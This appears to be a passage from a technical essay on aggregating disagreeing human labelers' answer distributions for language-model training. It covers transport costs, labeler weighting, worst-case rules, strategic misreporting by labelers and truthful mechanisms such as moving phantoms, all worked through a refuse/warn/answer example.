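Treating answers as ordered is easiest to defend for survey scales. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) argues for Wasserstein-1 because moving an answer from "strongly agree" to "agree" is a smaller change than moving it to "strongly disagree". Many questions have no such scale. *Demographic Pluralism* counts 59.3% of the questions in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, as ordered. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) found 18 unordered questions among the 193 it took from the World Values Survey. These last two papers use Wasserstein-1 for questions with ordered options and a measure that ignores order for the rest.

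If a developer puts the answers in order, labelers at both ends should see the middle answer as a compromise. This is plausible for refusing, warning and answering in full, since someone who wants a refusal will usually mind a warning less than full instructions. The example reports fit this order, because A's and B's probabilities fall from refusing to answering in full and C's rise. But a labeler who reports (0.50, 0, 0.50) may think a warning combines the drawbacks of the other two answers, and the order is wrong for that labeler.

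The order of numeric answers isn't always useful either. If one labeler is certain that Malaysia became independent in 1957 and another is certain of 1963, averaging their judgments with Wasserstein-2 puts all the probability on 1960, which neither believes.

When the answers have no natural order, a developer who imposes one lets the layout of the list affect the aggregate. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) points out that the Wasserstein distance relies on a meaningful distance between the answers. The median rule gives a different result for each order of the example answers (reversing an order changes nothing):

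| Order of the list | Refuse | Answer with a warning | Answer fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, warning, full | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Warning, refuse, full | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Refuse, full, warning | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

These are the three corners of the set that ties under total variation, so in this example the order acts only as a hidden tie-breaker. It can do more harm in other cases. If three labelers each recommend a different city for a holiday, Lisbon, Oslo or Rome, the median rule gives 100% to whichever city is in the middle of the list, which is Oslo in alphabetical order. The linear pool would give each city a third.

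### A cost between free-text answers

An order is one way to state how similar the answers are. A more general way is to give every pair of answers a cost c(a, b). A transport plan is a table T whose entry T(a, b) is the amount of probability that moves from answer a to answer b. Its row totals must equal P and its column totals must equal q. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

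W(P, q) = min over T of Σ_a Σ_b T(a, b) c(a, b).

If c is the distance between positions on a line, this is the Wasserstein-1 distance above. If c is 1 for any two different answers, it is total variation.

Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, illustrate the benefit of the Wasserstein distance with the next word a model produces when asked about a picture of a small cat. The reference policy outputs "cat", one trained model outputs "kitten" and another outputs "table". KL is infinite for both trained models, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for both. The Wasserstein distance, with a cost based on meaning, is smaller for "kitten" than for "table".

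A cost between answers would also help with near-duplicates. In the earlier example with two wordings of the refusal, the medians sum to only 0.50, so several distributions tie under total variation. One of them gives the full answer 60%, and the most even one gives every answer 25%. If the cost between the two refusals is zero, the Wasserstein distance treats them as one answer, and their combined probability returns to 0.60–0.70 however the labelers split it.

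Once the costs are fixed, finding the aggregate for a short list is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that software solves exactly. Choosing the costs is harder. They usually come from embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. *OTROPE* (2026), for example, bases its transport cost on embeddings of whole prompt–answer pairs.

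A common cost function is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) notes that it isn't a metric. It violates the triangle inequality for vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, where neighboring vectors are 0.5 apart but the outer two are 1.5 apart. The paper also describes the chordal distance, the straight-line distance between the vectors after scaling them to length 1, which obeys the triangle inequality. In the same example, the chordal distance is 1 between neighboring vectors and 1.73 between the outer two.

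*Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) represents each answer by the embeddings of all its tokens, which keeps detail that a single vector would discard. It defines the cost of turning one answer into another as the Wasserstein-2 distance between their sets of token embeddings.

Averaging the costs over all pairs of answers can't replace finding the lowest-cost transport plan. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) compares models by taking ten answers from each per prompt and averaging the cosine distance over all hundred pairs. That average isn't a divergence, because a model can have a nonzero distance from itself. For example, if a model gives two answers equally often and their embeddings are at right angles, its distance from itself is 0.5. The lowest-cost plan would leave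 all the probability in place, giving a distance of 0.

Embeddings can also measure the wrong kind of similarity. A refusal that explains why picking a lock is risky and full instructions for picking it share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so their vectors may be close even though labelers consider them opposites. A developer could check the transport costs by asking labelers which of two answers they would accept more readily in place of their favorite. The costs would then reflect which substitutions labelers object to, but this would require another round of questions.

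## Labeler weights and the worst-off labeler

After choosing a divergence, the developer must also decide how much weight to give each labeler and whether to minimize the sum of the divergences or the largest one. Either decision can change the winner even if the reports and the divergence stay the same.

### Where the weights come from

Weighting each labeler equally reproduces whatever mix of people the developer hired, so it is less neutral than it looks. Suppose A and B live in one country and C in another. Counting each country equally gives C half the weight. If one user in ten resembles C, matching the weights to the user population gives C 10% and A and B 45% each.

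| Weights | C's weight | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | 1/3 | (**0.437**, 0.230, 0.333) | (0.275, **0.384**, 0.341) |
| Equal per country | 1/2 | (0.330, 0.220, **0.450**) | (0.139, 0.373, **0.488**) |
| Matched to the population | 1/10 | (**0.586**, 0.244, 0.170) | (**0.541**, 0.303, 0.156) |

As C's weight increases, the top response in the linear pool changes from refusing to the full answer at 41%. In the geometric pool, it changes from refusing to the warning at 25%, then to the full answer at 38%.

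Developers often set the weights by accident, through the number of examples they have from each group. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained on survey answers from five countries, with 309 examples from China and 712 from Japan. Training that treats every example alike gives Japan 2.3 times China's weight. Dividing each country's loss by its number of examples gives the countries equal weight, but the weights then depend on where the developer draws the group boundaries. Splitting a group in two doubles its members' combined weight relative to everyone else's.

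Matching a population requires knowing which labelers represent whom. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) infers the possible mixes of evaluators from pairwise comparisons alone and trains the model in proportion. For example, if 60% of people prefer X to Y, at most 60% can have X as their favorite. Records of who gave each judgment help more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that even minimal information about annotators improves training, and that full feedback from every type of user makes it possible to learn the best single policy. Weighting cannot replace the judgments of people who never took part, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out about unrepresentative feedback.

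### Copies of a labeler

Suppose two accounts both submit C's report and split C's weight w equally. They contribute (w/2)P_C + (w/2)P_C to the linear pool and P_C^(w/2) × P_C^(w/2) to the geometric pool, so neither aggregate changes. The same holds for every rule that minimizes a weighted total, because the copies' terms add up to the original one. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* proves that the geometric pool stays the same even when the accounts sharing C's weight submit different reports, as long as the geometric pool of those reports, with their relative weights, equals P_C.

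If the second account gets its own full weight, C's report counts for half. The aggregates then match the "equal per country" row, and "answer fully" wins in both pools. One labeler rating the same prompt twice has the same effect.

### Whether more weight brings the aggregate closer

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) studies an auction in which advertisers bid to influence a text that their language models write together, token by token. Each model supplies a distribution over the next token, and the bids act as weights. A higher bid should buy an aggregate the advertiser prefers, but the auctioneer doesn't know which divergence describes the advertiser's loss. The paper therefore makes the weak assumption that an advertiser prefers one aggregate to another if it is at least as close to their own distribution on every token and errs in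 the same direction. Someone who wants (0.6, 0.4) prefers (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), but the assumption doesn't rank (0.5, 0.5) against (0.8, 0.2) because they err in opposite directions.

The linear pool passes this test, because raising a labeler's weight moves every probability in a straight line toward that labeler's. The geometric pool fails it. In their counterexample, the first labeler reports (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the second (0.5, 0.1, 0.4):

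| First labeler's weight | Geometric pool | Total variation distance from the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.500, 0.100, 0.400) | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | (5/9, 2/9, 2/9) | 0.18 |
| 1 | (0.500, 0.400, 0.100) | 0 |

Both labelers want the first answer half the time. It appears 50% of the time when the first labeler has no weight, and 56% of the time when that labeler has half the weight. The extra 6 percentage points come from the labelers' disagreement about the other two answers, as in Elkin and Pettigrew's rain example.

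So more weight can move the aggregate away from a labeler's report on one answer, but not away from the report as a whole, as the last column shows. For any rule that minimizes Σ_i w_i D(P_i, q), raising one labeler's weight while the others stay fixed never increases that labeler's own D, because the extra weight penalizes that D more heavily. A labeler whose loss is KL(q‖P_i) has no reason to object to the geometric pool, but one who cares mainly about a particular answer might.

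### Minimizing the largest divergence

Every rule so far adds up divergences, so small reductions for many labelers can outweigh a large increase for one. The alternative is to choose the q that minimizes the largest KL(P_i‖q). For the example reports, this minimax aggregate is (0.330, 0.195, 0.476), and "answer fully" gets the highest probability although only C put it first.

| Aggregate | A's KL(P_i‖q) | B's | C's | Average |
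|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.182 | 0.150 | 0.626 | 0.319 |
| Minimax | 0.376 | 0.333 | 0.376 | 0.362 |

The minimax aggregate is also a linear pool, with specially chosen weights. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) derives this in a few lines. For a fixed q, the largest divergence equals the largest weighted average that any weights can produce, since the worst weights put everything on the worst-off labeler:

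min_q max_i KL(P_i‖q) = min_q max_w Σ_i w_i KL(P_i‖q).

The sum is convex in q and linear in w, which allows us to swap the minimum and the maximum. For given weights, the minimizing q is the linear pool L_w, as before. What remains is

max_w Σ_i w_i KL(P_i‖L_w),

so the weights are those that put the labelers as far as possible, on average, from their own pool.

Information theorists call this last quantity the capacity of a channel. If a sender picks labeler i with probability w_i and a receiver sees one answer drawn from that labeler's report, the sum measures how much the answer reveals about which labeler the sender picked. The capacity is the maximum of this sum over the weights. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits the equality to Gallager and Ryabko and describes the capacity as the "radius" of the set of distributions. The aggregate is the center, and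 *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) identifies it as the mixture under the weights that achieve capacity.

In the example, those weights are 0.463 for A, 0.537 for C and zero for B. A and C lie on the boundary, at 0.376 nats (about 0.54 bits). B lies inside it, so small changes to B's report have no effect.

Putting q first gives a geometric pool by the same argument, again with special weights. Here it is (0.21, 0.35, 0.44). With sums, the direction of KL decided between refusing and the warning. With the largest divergence, the full answer wins in both directions. (The power pool at α = −∞ guards against each answer's lowest probability, not each labeler's divergence, and picks the warning.)

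### For and against the worst-case rule

Minimizing the maximum divergence guarantees that no labeler's divergence exceeds 0.376, whereas the linear pool leaves C at 0.626. However, it raises the average from 0.319 to 0.362. A small minority gets the same protection as a large one. The developer doesn't have to choose weights, and duplicate accounts have no effect, because a second copy of a report cannot raise the maximum.

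The main objection to the minimax aggregate is that it ignores how many labelers submit each report. If 99 labelers submit A's report and one submits C's, the linear pool assigns 11% to the full answer, but the minimax aggregate still assigns it 48%. The problem is worse with plain votes, because every answer with at least one vote gets an equal share, so 999 votes for X and one for Y produce an even split.

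The rule also responds the same way to a mistaken report as to a real minority view. Suppose C meant to enter (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) but reversed the columns. With the intended report, refusing would get at least 60%, as it does in any linear pool of the three reports. With the reversed report, "answer fully" wins. Under the equal-weight linear pool, refusing wins with either report.

I would therefore hesitate to apply the rule to individual labelers. It is easier to defend when applied to group averages, because averaging dilutes careless reports. The groups then have to be ones whose disagreement the developer takes seriously.

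### Training for the worst-off group

Ramesh and colleagues adapt DPO to minimize the worst group's loss. Their method keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by an exponential of the example's loss (corrected for group size), rescales the weights and updates the model with the weighted loss. Groups whose loss stays high therefore get more weight over time.

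In simulations with groups that differed only in size, weighting by inverse group size came fairly close to adaptive weighting. With groups of equal size but different preferences, inverse-size weighting had no effect, but the adaptive weights still helped. On the five-country survey data, the adaptive version of a DPO-like method, run on the small model Gemma-2B, improved the worst group's loss and accuracy over five runs. The second and fifth groups gained weight. If the numbering follows the paper's list of countries, these were Egypt and Japan, with 570 and 712 examples, so the worst-served groups were not the smallest.

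Ramesh and colleagues warn that the objective can be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a version that trades off worst-group performance against average performance. Their model is given the group's name in the prompt, so it can answer each group differently. The experiment tests how to divide training effort more than how to merge conflicting reports.

A labeler's expected log loss is KL(P_i‖q) plus the entropy of the labeler's own report, which no q can reduce. Minimizing the largest loss therefore favors labelers with spread-out reports. In the example, it gives about (0.38, 0.26, 0.36), and refusing wins because B's report is the most even. Minimizing the largest KL instead compares each labeler's loss with the lowest loss that labeler could have had, a difference economists call regret.

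Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, train a shared model to minimize the largest regret of any group, without knowing the groups in advance. A group's regret is the reward it loses when the shared model replaces its own. They first estimate the probability that each labeler belongs to each of several groups, train one model per group with those probabilities as weights, and repeat both steps. They then train the shared model, starting with equal group weights that grow exponentially with regret.

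They tested this on two data sets of simulated labelers. One drew choices from survey percentages for Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, and had 1,500 training users. The other used three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites.

| Method | Largest regret, survey data | Largest regret, personality data |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal largest regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One DPO model for everyone | 3.18 | 4.14 |
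| Equal mixture of the group models | 3.54 | 6.26 |

The gain is large on the survey data and modest on the personality data, where the second-worst group did slightly worse than under plain DPO (1.74 against 1.46). The method also needs the right groups, which one comparison per labeler can't reveal. If half the labelers strongly prefer X and half strongly prefer Y, the votes split evenly, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, under a linear reward model and some conditions on the data, having each labeler choose once among three answers is enough to identify the groups.

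Optimizing only for the worst-off group at every step can even give that group a lower score than less extreme weights would. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares three ways of combining group rewards in reinforcement learning: the average, the minimum, and adaptive weights that rise for groups with a poor record but never reach zero. In tests on three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, the adaptive weights improved the worst group's score by up to 28% over averaging. They also beat the minimum rule on that score for all three models when the task was to match national survey distributions. The minimum rule sometimes did better. On a ranking task with US demographic groups, for example, it gave one model a higher worst-group score than the adaptive weights did (0.294 against 0.285), but a lower average (0.434 against 0.499). These scores measure agreement with another model's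 predictions of each group's opinions.

Fixed weights and concern for the worst-off are separate settings, and a developer can use both. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use both to decide whose preferences should get scarce human labels. They maximize Σ_i w_i U_i^ρ/ρ, where U_i measures how accurately the training labels represent person i (plus a small constant). At ρ = 1 this is a weighted average, and lower values of ρ give more priority to people with low U_i. They prove that once ρ is negative enough, the allocation that is best for the worst-served person maximizes the sum whatever the weights, provided that allocation is unique. In an experiment with synthetic preferences, they gave a chosen group double weight, set ρ = −5 and used true labels for 20% of comparisons. Training then closed 75–86% of the gap between using only AI-generated labels and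 using only true ones.

A developer can also avoid the compromise by giving different groups different aggregates. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account, even when groups overlap. A group's distortion is the average rating it would get from its best fixed distribution over answers, divided by the average it actually gets. On human ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the worst group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a single distribution for everyone, chosen so that no other would beat it in pairwise comparisons. Giving each group its own favorite works for coffee because people don't mind what strangers drink. But labeler A may want the model to refuse C's dangerous request too, and this approach would ignore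 that preference.

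## Labelers who misreport to move the aggregate

A labeler who knows how the developer combines the reports can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting probabilities they don't believe. The aggregates discussed so far don't account for this.

Park and colleagues give an example with two answers and the power pool at α = −∞, which takes the lowest probability any labeler gave each answer and rescales. One labeler believes (0.6, 0.4), and all the others report (0.2, 0.8). If everyone reports honestly, the lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, and the aggregate is (1/3, 2/3). If the first labeler instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the lowest probabilities become 0.2 and 2/15, and the aggregate is (0.6, 0.4), which is that labeler's true belief. This works however many other labelers there are.

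Under the linear pool, C can also gain by misreporting, but less. If C reports (0, 0, 1), the pool becomes (0.433, 0.167, 0.400). "Answer fully" rises from 33% to 40%, and C's divergence KL(P_C‖q) falls from 0.63 to 0.54. C can't raise "Answer fully" further because each labeler controls only a third of the pool. A and B have a similar motive to misreport. If all three put 100% on their favorite answer, the pool is (0.667, 0, 0.333). The warning falls from 23% to 0, and the developer learns only the vote shares.

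The geometric pool has no such limit. If A's and B's reports contain no zeros, C can steer the pool to any distribution with no zeros by dividing out their influence. To get (0.01, 0.19, 0.80), C reports 99.78% for the full answer, 0.22% for the warning and about one in 20 million for refusing. C needs to know A's and B's reports to hit the target exactly, but a rough guess would move the pool much of the way there.

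Labelers can use the same tactics when they give ordinary comparisons. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that labelers can gain by misreporting under two methods designed for diverse preferences. Under one of these methods, a single strategic labeler can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, the labeler exaggerates a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about, which shifts the result on the features people do care about.

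### Charging labelers for their influence

Park and colleagues propose to charge each labeler for the effect of their report on everyone else. The idea comes from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which economists developed for auctions and public projects. The developer chooses the q that minimizes Σ_i D(P_i, q), as before, and charges labeler i

c_i = Σ_{j≠i} D(P_j, q) − min_p Σ_{j≠i} D(P_j, p).

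The first sum is the other labelers' total divergence from the actual aggregate. The second term is the lowest total they could have had without labeler i. The difference is the harm that i's report does to the others, and it is never negative.

To see why honesty is then the best strategy, let p_i be what labeler i really thinks. Their total loss is their own divergence plus the charge:

D(p_i, q) + Σ_{j≠i} D(P_j, q) − min_p Σ_{j≠i} D(P_j, p).

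Labeler i can't affect the last term. The rest is the total the developer minimizes when i reports p_i. An honest report therefore makes the developer minimize i's own loss, and no other report can lead to a better q for i. This holds whatever the other labelers report.

For the example reports, take D as KL(P_i‖q), which leads to the linear pool. With C present, A's divergence is 0.182 and B's is 0.150, a total of 0.332. Without C, the pool would be (0.65, 0.25, 0.10), and their divergences would total only 0.014. C's charge is the difference, 0.318. Here is what C can expect from three different reports:

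| C's report | Aggregate | C's divergence | C's charge | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (0.01, 0.19, 0.80) | (0.437, 0.230, 0.333) | 0.626 | 0.318 | 0.94 |
| Exaggerated: (0, 0, 1) | (0.433, 0.167, 0.400) | 0.542 | 0.453 | 0.99 |
| Copied from A and B: (0.65, 0.25, 0.10) | (0.650, 0.250, 0.100) | 1.570 | 0 | 1.57 |

Exaggerating lowers C's divergence by 0.085 but raises the charge by 0.135.

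By the same calculation, A pays 0.082 and B pays 0.059. C has by far the largest divergence from the aggregate and also pays about four times as much as A. This follows directly from charging labelers for their effect on others, but a developer who wants to hear from minorities may find it hard to justify.

### When the charges don't fit the labelers

The proof assumes that each labeler's real dissatisfaction equals D, in the same units as the charge. In a standard Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, people state how much each outcome is worth to them. Here a labeler submits only a distribution, and the developer uses D to infer how much they value each outcome, so labelers can't report that they care more or less than D implies.

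Suppose C cares k times as much as the formula assumes. If k is above about 1.6, the exaggerated report in the table beats the honest one, and some smaller exaggeration beats it for any k above 1. If k is below about a third, copying A and B beats honesty. A low k seems more likely for paid workers, who may never use the model. The charges would then push them to report what they expect the other labelers to say, which would hide the disagreement the developer wanted to measure.

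The shape of the dissatisfaction matters as much as its size. De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, give a small example in which one labeler wants (1, 0) and the other wants (0.5, 0.5). The linear pool of honest reports is (0.75, 0.25), but the second labeler can get exactly (0.5, 0.5) by reporting (0, 1). Now suppose the developer adds charges based on squared Euclidean distance, which also leads to the linear pool:

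| Second labeler's report | Aggregate | Charge | Total loss if squared distance is the true dissatisfaction | Total loss if ℓ1 distance is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Exaggerated: (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the labeler's dissatisfaction equals the ℓ1 distance, the charge is too small to deter misreporting. The developer then gets the wrong aggregate without knowing it, because the reports look like sincere disagreement.

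Charges can also fail if the developer computes them with a different divergence from the one the aggregate minimizes. This mistake is easy to make with KL because its two directions are easy to confuse. If the developer uses the geometric pool but both the charges and labelers' dissatisfaction follow KL(P_i‖q), C's total loss is lowest at the linear pool. C can move the geometric pool there by reporting about (0.05, 0.05, 0.90), which lowers its total loss by 0.23 compared with honest reporting.

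Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could charge labelers through taxes, or that a large AI company could do so through personalized payments. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. A developer could avoid billing labelers by paying each one a flat fee per prompt and deducting the charge from it. With three equally weighted labelers and KL(P_i‖q), no charge can exceed 2 log 3, or about 2.2, so a fee of that size would cover every charge. The fee doesn't depend on the reports, so it doesn't change anyone's incentives. Choosing how much money one unit of divergence is worth remains difficult. Park and colleagues' experiments do not test the charges.

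### Medians and phantom votes

Research on dividing a budget, which is mathematically the same problem, offers a way to avoid payments. Most of this work assumes that a voter's dissatisfaction is the ℓ1 distance between the division they want and the outcome. A rule is truthful if no voter can reduce that distance by misreporting, whatever the others report.

With two possible answers, each report is a single number, the probability of the first answer. Taking the median of these numbers gives labelers no reason to misreport. A labeler above the median can't move it by reporting a higher number, and reporting a number below it can only push the median away from what they want.

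When each labeler puts all probability on one answer, the plain median puts all probability on the majority's answer. To prevent this, a developer can add phantom votes, fixed numbers that no labeler submitted, and take the median of the real reports and the phantoms. The uniform phantom rule for n labelers places phantoms at 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. In Park and colleagues' example, three labelers report probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the first answer, the phantoms are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the median of all seven numbers is 1/3. If the labeler who reported 0.6 reports 13/15 instead, the median is still 1/3. Freeman and colleagues prove that, for two answers, this is the only truthful rule that treats labelers alike, changes continuously with the reports and returns the vote shares when labelers submit all-or-nothing votes.

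With three or more answers, separate medians usually don't sum to 1, and rescaling them would bring back the incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the problem by describing each labeler's reward model as a list of weights on features of the answers. They estimate the weights from comparisons and take the median of each weight, with an allowance for estimation error. The gain from lying then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler. The method requires that the model can raise or lower each feature independently. Probabilities over a list of answers don't meet that condition, because raising one lowers the rest.

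### The independent markets rule

Freeman and colleagues solve the problem by letting the phantoms move. Their independent markets rule works as follows for n labelers:

1. Place n + 1 phantoms at 0, t, 2t, …, nt, with t = 0 to start. (Phantoms that reach 1 stay there.)
2. For each answer, take the median of the labelers' probabilities and the phantoms.
3. Increase t until the medians sum to 1.

For the example reports, there are four phantoms:

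| t | Phantoms | Refuse | Answer with a warning | Answer fully | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0, 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The aggregate is (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). If C reports (0, 0, 1), every median at t = 0.25 stays the same, so C gains nothing.

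Some lies change the result, but never in the liar's favor. Suppose B wants (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) but reports (0.20, 0.70, 0.10). Before the phantoms move, the median for refusing drops from 0.50 to 0.25, further from the 0.60 B wants. The medians then sum to 0.75, so the phantoms rise until the sum is 1, which gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The ℓ1 distance between the result and what B wants rises from 0.30 to 0.53.

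Freeman and colleagues prove this. With fixed phantoms, a misreport can only move each median away from the labeler's true value, and the harm to the labeler is the sum of these moves. The phantoms then move just enough to make the medians sum to 1 again. This can't help the labeler by more than the misreport hurt, so the labeler can't gain by misreporting. The proof covers every mechanism whose phantoms rise continuously from 0. They call these moving phantom mechanisms.

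The same aggregate comes out of a game in which each labeler can spend up to one credit on each answer, and each answer's probability is its share of all the credits spent. At the aggregate above, refusing has 50%, which is less than A and B want, so each spends a full credit on it. Only B wants more than 25% for the warning, and only C wants more than 25% for the full answer, so each of those answers gets one credit. The totals of 2, 1 and 1 give (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). C already spends a full credit on the full answer and nothing on the others, so claiming to want it even more has no effect.

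The rule is proportional: if every labeler puts 100% on a single answer, each answer's aggregate probability is its share of the votes. At t = 1/n the phantoms are at 0, 1/n, …, 1, so the median for an answer with two votes out of three is 2/3. Minimizing the total ℓ1 distance, with ties broken in favor of the most even distribution, is also truthful, but it gives that answer 100%.

### What truthfulness costs

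The independent markets rule can leave every labeler worse off than necessary. If one labeler reports (0.8, 0.2, 0) and another (0.8, 0, 0.2), it returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which gives the first answer less than either wanted. Both would prefer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which halves each labeler's ℓ1 distance from the aggregate, from 0.4 to 0.2. Brandt and colleagues prove that with more than two answers and ℓ1 dissatisfaction, no truthful and proportional rule can always avoid this kind of loss.

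Truthful rules can also end up far from the linear pool. In the example of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), the uniform phantom rule returns (0.5, 0.5) for honest reports, the same result the second labeler could have obtained from the linear pool by lying. That result is an ℓ1 distance of 0.5 from the pool of the honest reports. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2022) proves that no truthful rule can guarantee a smaller distance. For moving phantom mechanisms with m answers, the bound rises to 1 − 1/m. De Berg and colleagues found truthful rules outside that family, but they proved the same bound for every truthful rule that treats labelers alike, treats answers alike and has an output that changes continuously with the reports.

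For three answers the bound is 2/3, so in the worst case a third of the probability is on different answers than in the linear pool. At least one rule attains this bound. The independent markets rule has a slightly larger worst-case distance, at least 0.686, which approaches the maximum of 2 as the list of answers grows. On the example reports, which are less extreme, the independent markets rule is only 0.17 from the linear pool.

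Truthful aggregation is harder when the outcome must be a single answer. A labeler's ℓ1 distance from answer a is 2(1 − P_i(a)), so the labeler ranks the answers by probability. The problem becomes an election, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the only truthful rule with three or more possible winners is to follow the same labeler every time. Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke (2025), in *Discrete Budget Aggregation*, extend this result to outcomes in whole units, such as ten examples divided among the answers, when labelers may report fractions. Truthfulness therefore depends on using the whole distribution as the training target, rather than only its most probable answer.

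These results assume ℓ1 dissatisfaction. The independent markets rule is not truthful if labelers care about Brandt and colleagues' measure, the smallest ratio of actual to desired share. In the earlier example, the labeler who believes (0.8, 0.2, 0) can report (0.82, 0.18, 0), which raises the first answer's share from 0.6 to 0.62 and the smallest ratio from 0.75 to 0.775.

For this kind of dissatisfaction, however, a better rule is to choose the q that maximizes the product of the labelers' smallest ratios. This rule is truthful, proportional and free of waste, and even a group of labelers can't gain by lying together. For the example reports it gives (0.444, 0.222, 0.333), almost the same as the linear pool. To use it, the developer would have to believe that labelers mind shortfalls in this particular way, and the reports contain no direct evidence of that.

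### Ordered answers

For ordered answers, Laraki and Varloot ask for truthfulness at every threshold, meaning that no labeler can misreport to bring the aggregate's probability of "this answer or an earlier one" closer to their own. Taking the median of the labelers' cumulative probabilities at each answer meets this condition. In the example, the medians give B's report, and the aggregate stays at (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) when C reports (0, 0, 1).

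To give minorities some influence, they add phantoms at 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n to each median. With three labelers the phantoms are 1/3 and 2/3:

| Threshold | A | B | C | Median with phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Refuse or answer with a warning | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

The aggregate is (0.60, 0.07, 0.33). These phantoms don't need to move, since cumulative medians need no correction. C has a third of the weight and gets a third of the probability on the full answer, and still can't gain by exaggerating. But the warning gets only 7%, although no labeler gave it less than 19%. This is a serious drawback for a developer who sees the warning, as the middle answer, as the natural compromise.

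The advantage is that truthfulness no longer depends on one exact formula for dissatisfaction. A lie can't reduce the gap at any threshold, so it can't help a labeler whose dissatisfaction grows with those gaps, as it does under the Wasserstein-1 distance, however they weight the thresholds. Under ℓ1, by contrast, a labeler's favorite distribution determines their entire ranking of outcomes, which Laraki and Varloot regard as a very narrow assumption.

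### Whether labelers misreport in practice

The closest behavioral evidence is a laboratory experiment on dividing budgets by Puppe and Rollmann, which Caragiannis and colleagues describe. When participants knew that their proposals would be averaged, they mostly pushed them to the extremes. They were often sincere under a rule that took medians and rescaled them, although misreporting can also help under that rule. People therefore seem to exploit an obvious opportunity to misreport more readily than a subtle one, and the linear pool offers an obvious one because it is also an average.

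Paid AI labelers should be less tempted to misreport than these participants, because they often don't know how the developer combines the reports, can't see what others submitted and may have no stake in the model. The temptation is stronger for labelers who do have a stake. Laraki and Varloot point to the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, whose recommendations the agency follows about 70% of the time and which have faced controversies over conflicts of interest. Experts whom a developer recruits to judge answers about their own industry, or activists who volunteer to rate political answers, have a similar motive to misreport. When only three people rate a prompt, each also has far more influence on that prompt's result than a voter has on a city budget.

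## How training changes the aggregate

Many developers never compute an aggregate and instead train a model on one data set containing everyone's judgments. The model still ends up with a single distribution over the answers to each prompt, and the training loss determines which one. Dütting and colleagues show that, of the two main kinds of training, cross-entropy training on everyone's labels gives the linear pool and reinforcement learning on averaged rewards gives a geometric pool.

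### Cross-entropy training

In pre-training and instruction fine-tuning, the developer adjusts a model to give the texts in a data set a higher probability. The loss for one example with answer y is −log q(y), where q is the model's distribution. If the answers in the data follow a distribution μ, the average loss is

−Σ_a μ(a) log q(a) = KL(μ‖q) + H(μ),

where H(μ) = −Σ_a μ(a) log μ(a) is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. Minimizing this loss, known as cross-entropy, therefore means minimizing KL(μ‖q), with the model in second place.

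If A, B and C each write 100 answers to the dangerous prompt, in proportion to their reports, the data set holds 131 refusals, 69 answers with a warning and 100 full answers. A model that fits this data perfectly gives the linear pool, in which refusing is the most likely response.

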